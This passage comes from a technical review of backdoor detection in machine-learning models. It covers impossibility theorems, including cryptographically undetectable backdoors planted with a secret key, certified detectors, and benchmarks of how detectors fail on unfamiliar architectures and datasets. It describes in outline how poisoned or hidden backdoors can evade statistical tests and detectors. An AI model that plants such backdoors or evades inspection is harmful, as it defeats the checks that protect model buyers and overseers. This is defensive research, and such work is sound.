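where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose the attacker's examples could never occur in clean data, and each of 500 training examples has a 1% chance of being one of them. The defender goes wrong only if no such example got into a poisoned set, and the error is 0.3%. The training data therefore contain plenty of evidence for someone who knows what to look for.

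### When the attack could be anything

To exclude attacks that barely change the data, Pichler and colleagues require $\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b) \ge 1-\eta$ for a small $\eta$. They then prove that, if there are $|X|$ possible examples, a universal detector with error $\alpha$ needs a training set of at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\eta|X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}} .$$

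If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any detector, however large the finite training set, there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. Extra clean images don't help, because this limit applies even to a defender who knows the clean distribution $P_0$ exactly.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of the $|X|$ possibilities, while the attacker draws only from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. The two distributions hardly overlap, but a defender who doesn't know which thousandth the attacker chose sees different, random-looking examples from either one. Repeated examples would reveal the attacker, but they become likely only when $N$ approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

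For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the minimum for CIFAR-10 is about $10^{3697}$ training images, while the real dataset has 50,000. Even for handwritten digits in pure black and white, it is about $10^{116}$. The bound can be met only for small tables such as Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, where it is about 59. Detection is provably possible when there are very few possible examples. With ten possible examples and 10% poisoning, a second theorem implies that about 26,500 training examples are enough for an error of 0.1.

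These numbers are so large because the theorem covers any data. In the birthday example, the clean images are random noise, while real photographs make up a tiny fraction of the $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-10 images. The definition doesn't require the attacker's examples to make the model misbehave, though Pichler and colleagues do give a toy example with a working backdoor. In it, an attacker who knows the defender's statistical test changes a two-class model's decisions and still passes the test. They call designing universal detectors "an exercise in futility", but say detection can work in specific scenarios.

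### Testing an image, and the link to unusual data

In the input-level version of the problem, the defender also receives the image to check. Let $r$ be the smaller of two probabilities: that the model and the image are both clean, and that the model is backdoored and the image has the trigger. If there are infinitely many possible examples, a universal detector's error is at least $r$.

If half of all models are backdoored and half of the images sent to those models contain the trigger, $r$ is 25%. A detector that never raises an alarm is also wrong 25% of the time, so no universal detector can do better. Seeing the triggered image helps methods such as STRIP, which assume something about how triggers behave, but doesn't make a universal guarantee possible.

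Pichler and colleagues also connect backdoors to out-of-distribution detection, the problem of deciding whether new data come from the same source as known clean data. A defender with the training set and some clean examples has the same problem. It is learnable if one algorithm approaches the lowest possible error as the number of clean examples grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues prove that learnability is equivalent to the defender doing almost as well as someone who knows both distributions.

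Whether detection is possible therefore depends on how far the defender can narrow down the permitted data and attacks. But this equivalence applies to defenders who have the training set, and someone with only the finished model might do worse.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Pichler and colleagues place no limit on the defender's computing power. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask what a defender with realistic computing power can do. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest service to train a loan classifier. The service keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

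A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one that the same training algorithm would honestly produce. An efficient test is one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the model's size. With query access, the tester can submit inputs and read the answers. With full access, the tester has the architecture, the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that undetectable backdoors exist in these cases:

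| Tester's access | Assumption | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | One-way functions exist | Classifiers from any training procedure |
| Full | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Random Fourier feature classifiers |
| Full | Sparse principal component analysis is hard | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on their difficulty. Sparse principal component analysis means finding a weak pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables. Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist and that lattice problems and sparse principal component analysis are hard, but nobody has proved any of this.

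The query-access theorem applies to ordinary vision networks. It rules out a reliable test that only submits images and doesn't use the key. It also limits trigger inversion, because without the key even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this kind of backdoor from someone inspecting the weights, who might recognise it without finding a trigger.

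The full-access theorems cover much simpler models. A random Fourier feature classifier has the form

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big) ,$$

where training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the values $g_i$ and $b_i$ stay random. A ResNet or a vision transformer learns all its layers by gradient descent, and there is no corresponding theorem for such networks. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept and leave open whether these backdoors could survive further training. Their statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is therefore too broad for a defender who has the weights of an ordinary vision network.

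A backdoor that cannot be detected can sometimes still be neutralised. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. The defender has to know roughly how much the trigger could change the input, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate.

The cryptographic results also don't apply to every way of planting a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model when to activate the backdoor, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. This attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

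That result is about reconstructing a backdoor, and Kaneko says it doesn't cover detection. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples with and without the trigger, which someone checking a downloaded model usually lacks. The experiments used language models, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of network.

### Defending against a randomly chosen trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, limit the attacker in a different way, by leaving the choice of trigger to chance. They define a game for a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that label each input 0 or 1:

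1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It has to disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but may disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

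Christiano and colleagues study input-level detection in a setting where the attacker knows the defender's method and the defender has the function's full description. They chose input-level detection because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that model-level detection can be impossible.

It matters that the attacker chooses $f$ before learning the trigger. Suppose the class consists of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger $x^*$ could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function that singles out a random input, along with an unrelated input to check, and could only guess which case it was. Because the attacker has to commit to $f$ first, the backdoor has to be an unusual addition to $f$ and can't be the removal of something that was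 already there.

With unlimited computation, the defender's highest possible probability of success is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\big) .$$

The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class $\mathcal F$ can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. $\Theta$ means that the formula is correct up to a constant factor.

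The defender tests an input by relearning the function. They label a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, use the sample to predict the label of the input under test, and repeat this with new samples. If most predictions differ from the suspect function's label for that input, the defender raises an alarm. The samples must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that most of them contain no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ.

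The proof gives a failure rate of about $15\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon$. For a class with a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this rate is 0.15%. If the VC dimension were 11 million, roughly the number of parameters in a ResNet-18, a 1% failure rate would require the backdoor to affect no more than about one input in 16 billion. The small drop in clean accuracy with the *BadNets* yellow square means that the honest and backdoored networks disagreed on at least 0.7% of the clean test cases, which is too many for the guarantee to be useful.

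Relearning can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class. They also prove that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation, though a trained network can be hard to understand for more mundane reasons.

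Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to each input. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them usually needs a long series of tests to single them out, so the defender can count the tests applied to a given input. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 tests or more. Christiano and colleagues would like to find similar checks for other kinds of model, but they know of few examples.

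The positive results don't apply when the attacker chooses the trigger, as when someone pastes a yellow square on road signs. The impossibility result for circuits still applies, because an attacker who can choose any trigger can choose one at random.

### What worst-case results mean for ordinary attacks

An impossibility theorem means that every detector of a certain kind fails against some attack, but not necessarily against one that people normally use. HTell's high detection rate, for example, doesn't conflict with any of the theorems, because HTell relies on traces that standard attacks leave in the last layer, and a universal detector can't rely on traces of this kind.

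Detecting standard attacks doesn't refute the theorems, however many models the benchmark contains. Refuting them would require finding an error in a proof or showing that an assumption is false, for example with a fast algorithm for the lattice problems. The theorems don't establish how close a real attacker can come to the worst case in an ordinary network, which is what matters to someone buying a vision model. Tests against adaptive attackers provide more direct evidence of that.

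### How far apart the clean and backdoored tasks are

Another approach compares a clean model's task with the task that the attacker wants the backdoored model to perform. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes each task as a distribution over inputs and labels, and defines the backdoor distance $d$ as the total variation distance between the two distributions. Reese and colleagues include a version of the resulting theorem in the TrojAI final report.

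Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and $A(B)$ the same inputs with the trigger added. Three other quantities determine the bound:

- $\kappa = \Pr(B)/\Pr(A(B))$ is how many times rarer the triggered inputs are than the originals in ordinary data.
- $\beta$ is the weight that the attacker's task gives to triggered inputs, relative to $\Pr(B)$. It corresponds to a poisoning rate of $\beta/(1+\beta)$.
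- $\Delta$ measures how much the outputs on triggered inputs differ between the two tasks, from 0 to 1.

If $\kappa\beta \ge 1$, so that triggered inputs are at least as common in the attacker's task as in ordinary data, then

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\Big)\Pr(B) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B), \qquad Z = 1 - \Pr(A(B)) + \beta\Pr(B) .$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The distance is at most the share of the attacker's task that consists of triggered inputs, and it can fall below that only to the extent that ordinary data already contains such inputs with the same outputs.

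Suppose the trigger works on half of all inputs, triggered inputs are 1,000 times rarer than the originals, and the outputs differ completely. Then $\Pr(B) = 0.5$, $\kappa = 1000$ and $\Delta = 1$, so the two bounds are equal. For $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is 1.0495 and the distance is about 0.048. For $\beta = 0.01$, $Z$ is 1.0045 and the distance is about 0.005. Reducing the surplus probability on triggered inputs tenfold therefore reduces the distance by about the same factor. Given one random input and label, someone could identify the task correctly 52.4% of the time in the first case and 50.2% in the second.

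Reducing $\beta$ makes the attack succeed less often. When Tang and colleagues planted a *BadNets* patch in CIFAR-10 models, its success rate was almost 100% with $\beta = 0.1$, 69% with 0.01 and 39% with 0.005. They also measured the distance for five known attacks that try to be stealthy in different ways. For four of them, it was at least 94% of $\beta\Pr(B)$ at every setting, so hiding the trigger from people had hardly brought the two tasks closer together. The distances are rough estimates because calculating $\kappa$ requires the probability of an image, which they had to estimate with an image generator.

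Real backdoored models may be further from clean ones than in the theorem's ideal case, because two effects increase the distance. Reese and colleagues point out that slightly altered triggers often work too, and that planting a backdoor can change a model's answers on some images without a trigger.

A detector can still succeed when the distance is small. A trigger that works on only one class in ten has $\Pr(B) = 0.1$, which reduces the distance in the first example to about 0.01, but the pairwise search found most of the single-source backdoors in its tests. The distance measures what a defender can learn from random examples, and a defender who has the model can also search for the rare inputs on which it misbehaves.

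### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a certified backdoor detector whose guarantee covers only attacks with triggers that change the image only slightly and still work under added noise. In a model with such a backdoor, ordinary images lie close to a region that the model assigns to the target class, so noise alone should push some of them into it.

CBD takes one correctly classified image from each of the $K$ classes and makes 1,024 noisy copies of each. For each image, it records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It then averages these shares over the $K$ images and takes the largest average as its score. In a hypothetical example with four classes, a clean model nearly always classifies the noisy copies correctly, so each class gets about a quarter of them and the score is about 0.25. If a backdoor causes the model to assign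 30% of the copies from the other three classes to the target class, the score rises to about 0.48.

To set a threshold, the defender trains clean "shadow" models on a small clean dataset. With 100 shadow models and a 5% significance level, CBD raises an alarm if the suspect model's score is higher than those of at least 95 of them. Let $\tau$ be the resulting threshold, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho$ the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the $K$ images, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Let $\pi$ be the smallest share of noisy copies that stay in the target class after someone adds the trigger to one of these images. Detection is guaranteed if

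$$\rho < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. A trigger that resists noise better has a higher $\pi$ and can be larger without escaping the guarantee. With $\sigma = 1.14$, the value used for CIFAR-10, and invented values of $\pi = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.4$, the limit is about 2.2.

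That is a severe restriction. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel from black to white gives a $\rho$ of 1.7, and changing a 4 × 4 square gives 6.9. Xiang and colleagues first tested random patterns with a size of at most 0.75. At the best settings, the guarantee covered 98% of these attacks on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 84% on house numbers and 40% on TinyImageNet. It covered far fewer of the ordinary patches in a second test:

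| Trigger | Traffic signs: detected / guaranteed | House numbers: detected / guaranteed | CIFAR-10: detected / guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90% / 15% | 95% / 65% | 75% / 25% |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% / 85% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Blended pattern | 95% / 35% | 90% / 80% | 60% / 40% |
| None (clean models flagged) | 0% | 0% | 25% |

A guarantee of detection is worthless without a limit on false alarms, since a detector that flags every model never misses a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues prove such a limit by assuming that shadow models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models. The assumption held on all four datasets, probably because the shadow models had less training data.

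The results in the table come from a version that ignores the 20 highest shadow scores as outliers. This lowers the threshold, so the guarantee covers more backdoors, but it also raises the upper bound on the false positive rate. With 100 shadow models, that bound averages about 6% if the defender keeps all the scores and about 25% without the top 20. On CIFAR-10, the measured false positive rate rose from 0% to 25%, while the share of patch backdoors covered by the guarantee rose from 5% to 25%.

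The defender doesn't know $\rho$ or $\pi$ for a suspect model, so the absence of an alarm rules out only a backdoor with one trigger and one target class that satisfies the inequality. WaNet's warp doesn't satisfy it, and CBD also fails to detect the warp in practice. Xiang and colleagues reply that such fragile triggers rarely survive noise. When they took a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies of each image, the warp's success rate fell quickly with little loss of clean accuracy, but a defender would have to repeat the vote for every image the model processes.

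## How detection depends on architecture, dataset, training settings and task

Researchers usually develop a detector on a few kinds of model and then test it on the same kinds. A buyer's model may have another architecture or another number of classes, may have been trained in an unusual way, or may do something other than classify images. Any of these differences can make a detector unreliable, even if it did well in the researchers' tests.

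### Learned detectors on unfamiliar architectures

*ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested learned detectors on architectures that weren't in their training collections. The detectors, MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns, both send a model a fixed set of artificial images and classify its outputs. The training collection had 256 clean and 256 backdoored models of each of three architectures: a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet-18. The test models included these three architectures and three others designed to need little computation, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0.

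The table gives the average AUCs on familiar and new architectures, in that order. ArcGen is the detector that Yang and colleagues propose.

| Dataset and trigger | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Traffic signs, blended | 0.91 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.47 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| Handwritten digits, patch | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
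| Handwritten digits, blended | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.69 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.89 |

On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the two older detectors performed little or no better than chance on new architectures. They did better on handwritten digits, though their AUCs still fell by about 0.17.

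Both detectors use the model's output probabilities as features. When Yang and colleagues plotted these features in two dimensions, models with different architectures formed separate clusters. Two networks with different architectures can respond differently to the same artificial image, even if they were trained on the same photographs. The detector learns to separate clean from backdoored models only within the clusters in its training collection.

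Universal Litmus Patterns had an AUC of only 0.31 or 0.32 on the EfficientNetB0 traffic-sign models, so it tended to rank clean models above backdoored ones. The outputs that indicated a backdoor in the familiar architectures apparently indicated the opposite in this one. A simple shift between clusters wouldn't explain this. If the outputs of all EfficientNetB0 models were off by the same amount, a linear detector would need a new threshold but would still rank the models correctly.

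### How ArcGen aligns the features

ArcGen adds two layers between the model's outputs and the detector. If $q$ is the set of query images, $m$ the suspect model and $a$ the added layers, the features are

$$e = a(m(q)) .$$

The defender trains the queries, the added layers and the final classifier $g$ together. At the same time, a separate network called the discriminator learns to identify a model's architecture from its features. Let $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ be the classifier's loss and $L_{\text{arch}}$ the discriminator's. The discriminator minimises $L_{\text{arch}}$, while the rest of the system solves

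$$\min_{q,\,a,\,g}\; \big[\, L_{\text{backdoor}} - \lambda L_{\text{arch}} \,\big] .$$

The features therefore have to indicate whether a model is backdoored without revealing its architecture. With three equally common architectures, a discriminator that cannot distinguish them has a loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

ArcGen also uses groups of backdoored models that have the same trigger and target class but different architectures. After every fifth pass through the collection, it adjusts the queries and the added layers to make the features of models in the same group more similar. During training, it also randomly sets some of the models' weights to zero to imitate a wider range of architectures.

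Yang and colleagues tested their method on traffic-sign models with patch triggers, with and without its two alignment losses. On new architectures, the full method had an average AUC of 0.80. Removing one loss gave 0.76 or 0.80, depending on which, and removing both gave 0.53, the same as MNTD. The improvement therefore probably comes from the alignment and not just from better tuning.

The added layers were essential. When Yang and colleagues moved them from the features to the final classifier, the AUC was close to 0.5 even on familiar architectures. Only changes to the query images could then hide each model's architecture, and training didn't converge.

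Yang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 42.5%, which is the difference between AUCs of 0.97 for ArcGen and 0.55 for MNTD on one combination of dataset, trigger and architecture. ArcGen's average advantage over MNTD on new architectures in the table above is 0.23, which is still large. However, ArcGen's AUC varied a lot between architectures. On traffic signs with patch triggers, it was 0.94 for MobileNetV2, 0.84 for ShuffleNetV2 and 0.62 for EfficientNetB0.

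The choice of training architectures can matter more than their number. When Yang and colleagues replaced the simple network in the collection with MobileNetV2, ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 rose from 0.62 to 0.90. The two architectures consist largely of the same kind of building block, which probably explains much of the gain. But adding the simple network back as a fourth architecture lowered the AUC to 0.73. Adding it to a collection of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 models also lowered the AUC, from 0.83 to 0.76. A defender who knows the suspect model's architecture should therefore train the detector on related ones, but a defender with only black-box access may not know the architecture.

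In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ArcGen on models that classify ten ImageNet categories and tested it on models that classify ten different categories. Compared with a test on the original categories, the AUC for patch triggers fell by 0.06 to 0.11 on the five new architectures, to between 0.73 and 0.83. On two of the three architectures used in training, it stayed the same or rose slightly. A detector that works on new categories when the architecture was used in training may still perform worse when both are new.

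ArcGen can only inspect models with the same number of classes as the models in its collection, because a different number of classes means a different number of outputs. The defender has to train another detector for each number of classes, and probably another collection of models too. Training one collection took 48 hours on eight graphics cards.

### Detectors that inspect one model at a time

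MM-BD compares the classes within a single model, so it does not have to be trained on models of each architecture. Its results still depended heavily on architecture when Yang and colleagues tested it. With patch triggers, its AUC on traffic signs was 0.96 for ResNet-18 and 0.49 for EfficientNetB0. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.94 and 0.45, respectively. For three vision transformers trained on ImageNet categories, the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53.

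Backdoors evidently affect the outputs of different architectures differently. Detectors that rely on outputs may work poorly on EfficientNetB0, which would also explain part of ArcGen's low AUC.

In the HTell experiments, Yu and colleagues tested several detectors on five architectures backdoored with eight kinds of patch. These are the shares of backdoored models detected, for CIFAR-10 and then traffic signs:

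| Architecture | Row-sum test | MM-BD | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 59% / 78% | 88% / 43% | 97% / 98% |
| VGG-16 | 3% / 45% | 19% / 85% | 100% / 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% / 100% | 6% / 18% | 100% / 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 97% / 100% | 25% / 78% | 97% / 100% |
| PreactResNet-18 | 0% / 0% | 47% / 95% | 97% / 95% |

MM-BD's performance depends on the combination of architecture and dataset, so it isn't enough to test architectures on one dataset and datasets on one architecture. It did better on traffic signs with VGG-16 but better on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNet-B3. On CIFAR-10 with GoogLeNet, it flagged 6% of the backdoored models and half of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing.

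For each combination, HTell detected at least 95% of the backdoored models and flagged at most one of the 20 clean ones. Its detection rate also varied little across datasets in the larger benchmark of 14 architectures, from 97% on CIFAR-10 to 99% on traffic signs and TinyImageNet and 100% on handwritten digits. Yu and colleagues had set up HTell separately for each architecture, so these rates can be compared with ArcGen's results on familiar architectures but not with its results on new ones.

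HTell usually uses uniform probes for models whose features are never negative, as SqueezeNet's are. But SqueezeNet's head is a convolution followed by averaging, which smooths out the response to such probes. Yu and colleagues therefore use normally distributed probes with a larger spread, whose strongest responses survive the averaging. Someone who applied the usual rule to a new architecture with a similar head could miss the backdoor.

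Network size had little effect on HTell's detection rate. Out of 48 backdoored models of each size, it detected 45 ResNet-18s, 48 ResNet-34s and 44 ResNet-50s, while BARBIE detected 44, 22 and 13 respectively. Yu and colleagues ran BARBIE's search for the same number of steps on every network, and suggest that the larger ones may need more.

The share of poisoned training images mattered more. Across the three sizes, HTell found all 48 backdoors when the attackers had poisoned 10% of the images and 43 when they had poisoned 1%. The row-sum test found 43 at 10% and 32 at 1%. Most of the models in this benchmark were trained with one standard recipe, so the results provide little evidence about how other settings, such as the learning rate, affect detection.

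### TrojAI detectors on models from other rounds

Reese and colleagues ran each detector submitted to TrojAI's image-classification rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds. Several properties of the models changed at once between rounds. They scored the detectors by cross-entropy.

Many teams' detectors did poorly even on their own round. Those that did well mostly lost that advantage elsewhere:

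- Purdue's August 2020 detectors worked well on their own round, slightly on December's models and poorly on February's. SRI's also did well on their own round and carried over slightly to both of the others.
- In December, the San Diego team's detectors did well on that round and poorly on the other two. Several of Purdue's did well on both December's and August's models, but none did well on February's.
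- In February 2021, SRI's detectors did well only on their own round. Some of Purdue's also did well on August's models and reasonably on December's.

Reese and colleagues count Purdue's progress as a success for the programme. That progress is good evidence that one detector can cover several kinds of model, but much weaker evidence that it will work on an unfamiliar kind, because by February 2021 the teams had long had access to the training models from the earlier rounds. Running an old detector on newer models is a harder test, and even Purdue's results on it were mostly poor.

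Cross-entropy may exaggerate the failures, because a detector that scores poorly on it may still rank the models correctly. Such a detector would need only recalibration with a few labelled models from the new round, whereas one that ranks them wrongly needs a redesign. AUCs would have shown which detectors still ranked the models correctly.

Detectors can also overfit to individual models. In the February 2021 round, three of Purdue's first four submissions did very well on the public training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The next submission did worse on the training models and better on the other two sets. Reese and colleagues found no sign that the teams had overfit their detectors to the hidden test models, since results on the test and holdout sets were similar.

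### Which properties of a model make detection harder

Reese and colleagues also studied how a detector's accuracy varies with the properties of the model it inspects. For each of the better detectors, they trained a decision tree to predict from a model's settings whether the detector would classify that model correctly. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it, to estimate how much each setting contributed to the tree's prediction.

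In the February 2021 round, the model's architecture shifted detection accuracy by an average of 0.5 percentage points, and the set of background images by 0.9. The share of training images with the trigger shifted accuracy by 8.4 points, the number of classes by 5.4 and the number of training epochs by more than 4. Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about whether a higher share of triggered images makes detection harder or easier.

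The direction of an effect also changed between rounds:

| Property of the model | Image classification, February 2021 | Object detection, August 2022 | Image classification, September 2022 | Object detection, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | Easier | Easier | Harder | Harder |
| More training epochs | Easier | Harder | – | Harder |
| Higher learning rate | – | Easier | Harder | – |
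| Fewer classes | Depends on the team | – | Harder | Harder |

A buyer therefore can't use these results to decide whether a particular model will be hard to inspect. Accuracy and the number of epochs are especially difficult to interpret because the test team didn't set them directly. For example, a difficult dataset could lower a model's accuracy, lengthen its training and separately affect the detector.

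The number of classes may better explain why detection accuracy varies. In the September 2022 round, detectors correctly classified 76% of the models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with 15 or more. Tests that look for an unusual class have fewer others to compare it with when a model has few classes, though this wouldn't explain the difference for every kind of detector.

The type of trigger also affected detection. In the same round, detection accuracy fell by more than 20 points on backdoored models that had no colour-filter trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that a change to the whole image can be easier to detect than a small local one. One would expect the opposite from Neural Cleanse, which looks for triggers that fit a mask and pattern, but by then several teams were analysing weights, where a filter can leave a trace without fitting that form.

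The published margins of error make some of these findings look more certain than they are. In the August 2022 round, 70 detectors judged 144 models. They were right 94.1% of the time about models trained for fewer than four epochs and 74.5% of the time about the rest, with margins of 0.7 and 1.2 points. Those margins would be correct if the roughly 10,000 judgements were independent, but different detectors often make the same mistake about the same model. If all 70 always agreed, the first group would effectively have only 66 observations and the second 78, and the margins would be about 6 and 10 points.

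The difference between the two groups would still be clear, but the result for learning rate in that round is much weaker. Detectors correctly classified 68% of the models trained with the lowest learning rates and 85% of the others. The first group contained only about 16 models, so the margin of error for its 68% could be as large as 23 points.

The decision trees may also fit chance patterns. Reese and colleagues report that the trees reproduced the detectors' results with F1 scores of 95–97%, but calculated these scores on data that included the models used to train the trees. A deep tree can memorise a few hundred models. In the February 2021 round, the test set covered about 300 of roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings.

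### Whether TrojAI contradicts ArcGen

Architecture shifted detection accuracy by half a point in TrojAI, but MNTD dropped almost to chance on a new architecture. The results probably differ because the TrojAI teams had training models with architectures similar to those in the test. Each round came with training models of the same general kind as the test models. Yang and colleagues deliberately left the tested architectures out of MNTD's training collection. On the traffic-sign architectures that were in the collection, MNTD did fairly well, with AUCs from 0.87 to 0.97.

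Reese and colleagues also filtered the detectors before measuring their sensitivity. By default, they kept only those with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. A detector that failed on one common architecture would often have missed these thresholds and been left out of the analysis.

Some sensitivity remained even so. These are the shares of models that three teams judged correctly in the September 2022 round:

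| Team | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Indiana | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| SRI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

There were about 72 models of each architecture, so the 28-point gap between Indiana's results on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Reese and colleagues chose these teams because their results varied most, and describe the effect of architecture across all teams as low. But a buyer runs one particular detector, and the average over teams doesn't show how badly that detector may do on a given architecture.

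Running the older detectors on the September 2022 models would have helped settle the question, since that round included vision transformers. Reese and colleagues tried, but PyTorch had changed in the meantime and the detectors couldn't load the new models. A buyer could have the same problem with any detector that nobody maintains.

### How defences change across architectures and datasets

Abad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison across both architectures and datasets. They tested defences on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The experiments that finished took more than 170 days of computing time.

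Most of these experiments measure a model's clean accuracy and attack success rate after a defence has cleaned the training data, changed the training, repaired the model or filtered its inputs. The results are only indirect evidence about detectors, because a defence can lower the attack success rate without identifying any backdoor, or by making the model useless.

The dataset had a large effect. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which repairs a trained model, was among the best methods on CIFAR-100, where it left convolutional networks with roughly 65% to 75% clean accuracy and about 25% attack success. On ImageNet-1K, it severely reduced clean accuracy on every architecture tested.

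Only Meta-Sift worked well there, with attack success of at most about 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66–80%. But it works on the data before training, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

Results also depended on architecture. On CIFAR-100, a training method called Trap and Replace reduced attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. On MNIST, many defences that left the convolutional networks accurate substantially reduced the transformer's accuracy. Abad and colleagues infer that designers have tuned many defences to convolutional networks.

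SCALE-UP is closer to a detector because it checks incoming images. With SCALE-UP in use on CIFAR-100, triggers still worked 49% of the time when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned and 84% of the time when 20% was, averaged over the attacks and architectures. It evidently didn't catch enough of the additional successful attacks at the higher rate, even though more poisoning plants a stronger backdoor, which should make predictions on triggered images more stable under brightening and the images easier to catch.

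Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some look worse than they could be. The choice is still realistic, since a defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has little basis for tuning. When they repeated one experiment ten times with the same attack, dataset and architecture, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. A difference between two architectures may therefore be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same experiment.

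Abad and colleagues measured each defence's consistency by calculating how far its attack success rate on each of three datasets was from its average across them. The most consistent defences were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. But the first two reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K almost to zero and PDB failed to run on that dataset, so consistency is of little use without a check that the defended model still works.

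In a separate, much smaller experiment, Abad and colleagues tested detection by poisoning ten models and scanning them with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. The scanners detected successful BadNets attacks across the architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks, which keep the correct labels on poisoned images. On average, the scanners did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures.

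This fits the idea that researchers have tuned detectors to the architecture they use most, but ten models are far too few to establish it. The experiment also appears to have included no clean models, so it gives no false positive rates. UNICORN couldn't process the greyscale MNIST images without changes to its code, so even the number of colour channels can affect whether a method runs.

### From classifying images to finding objects

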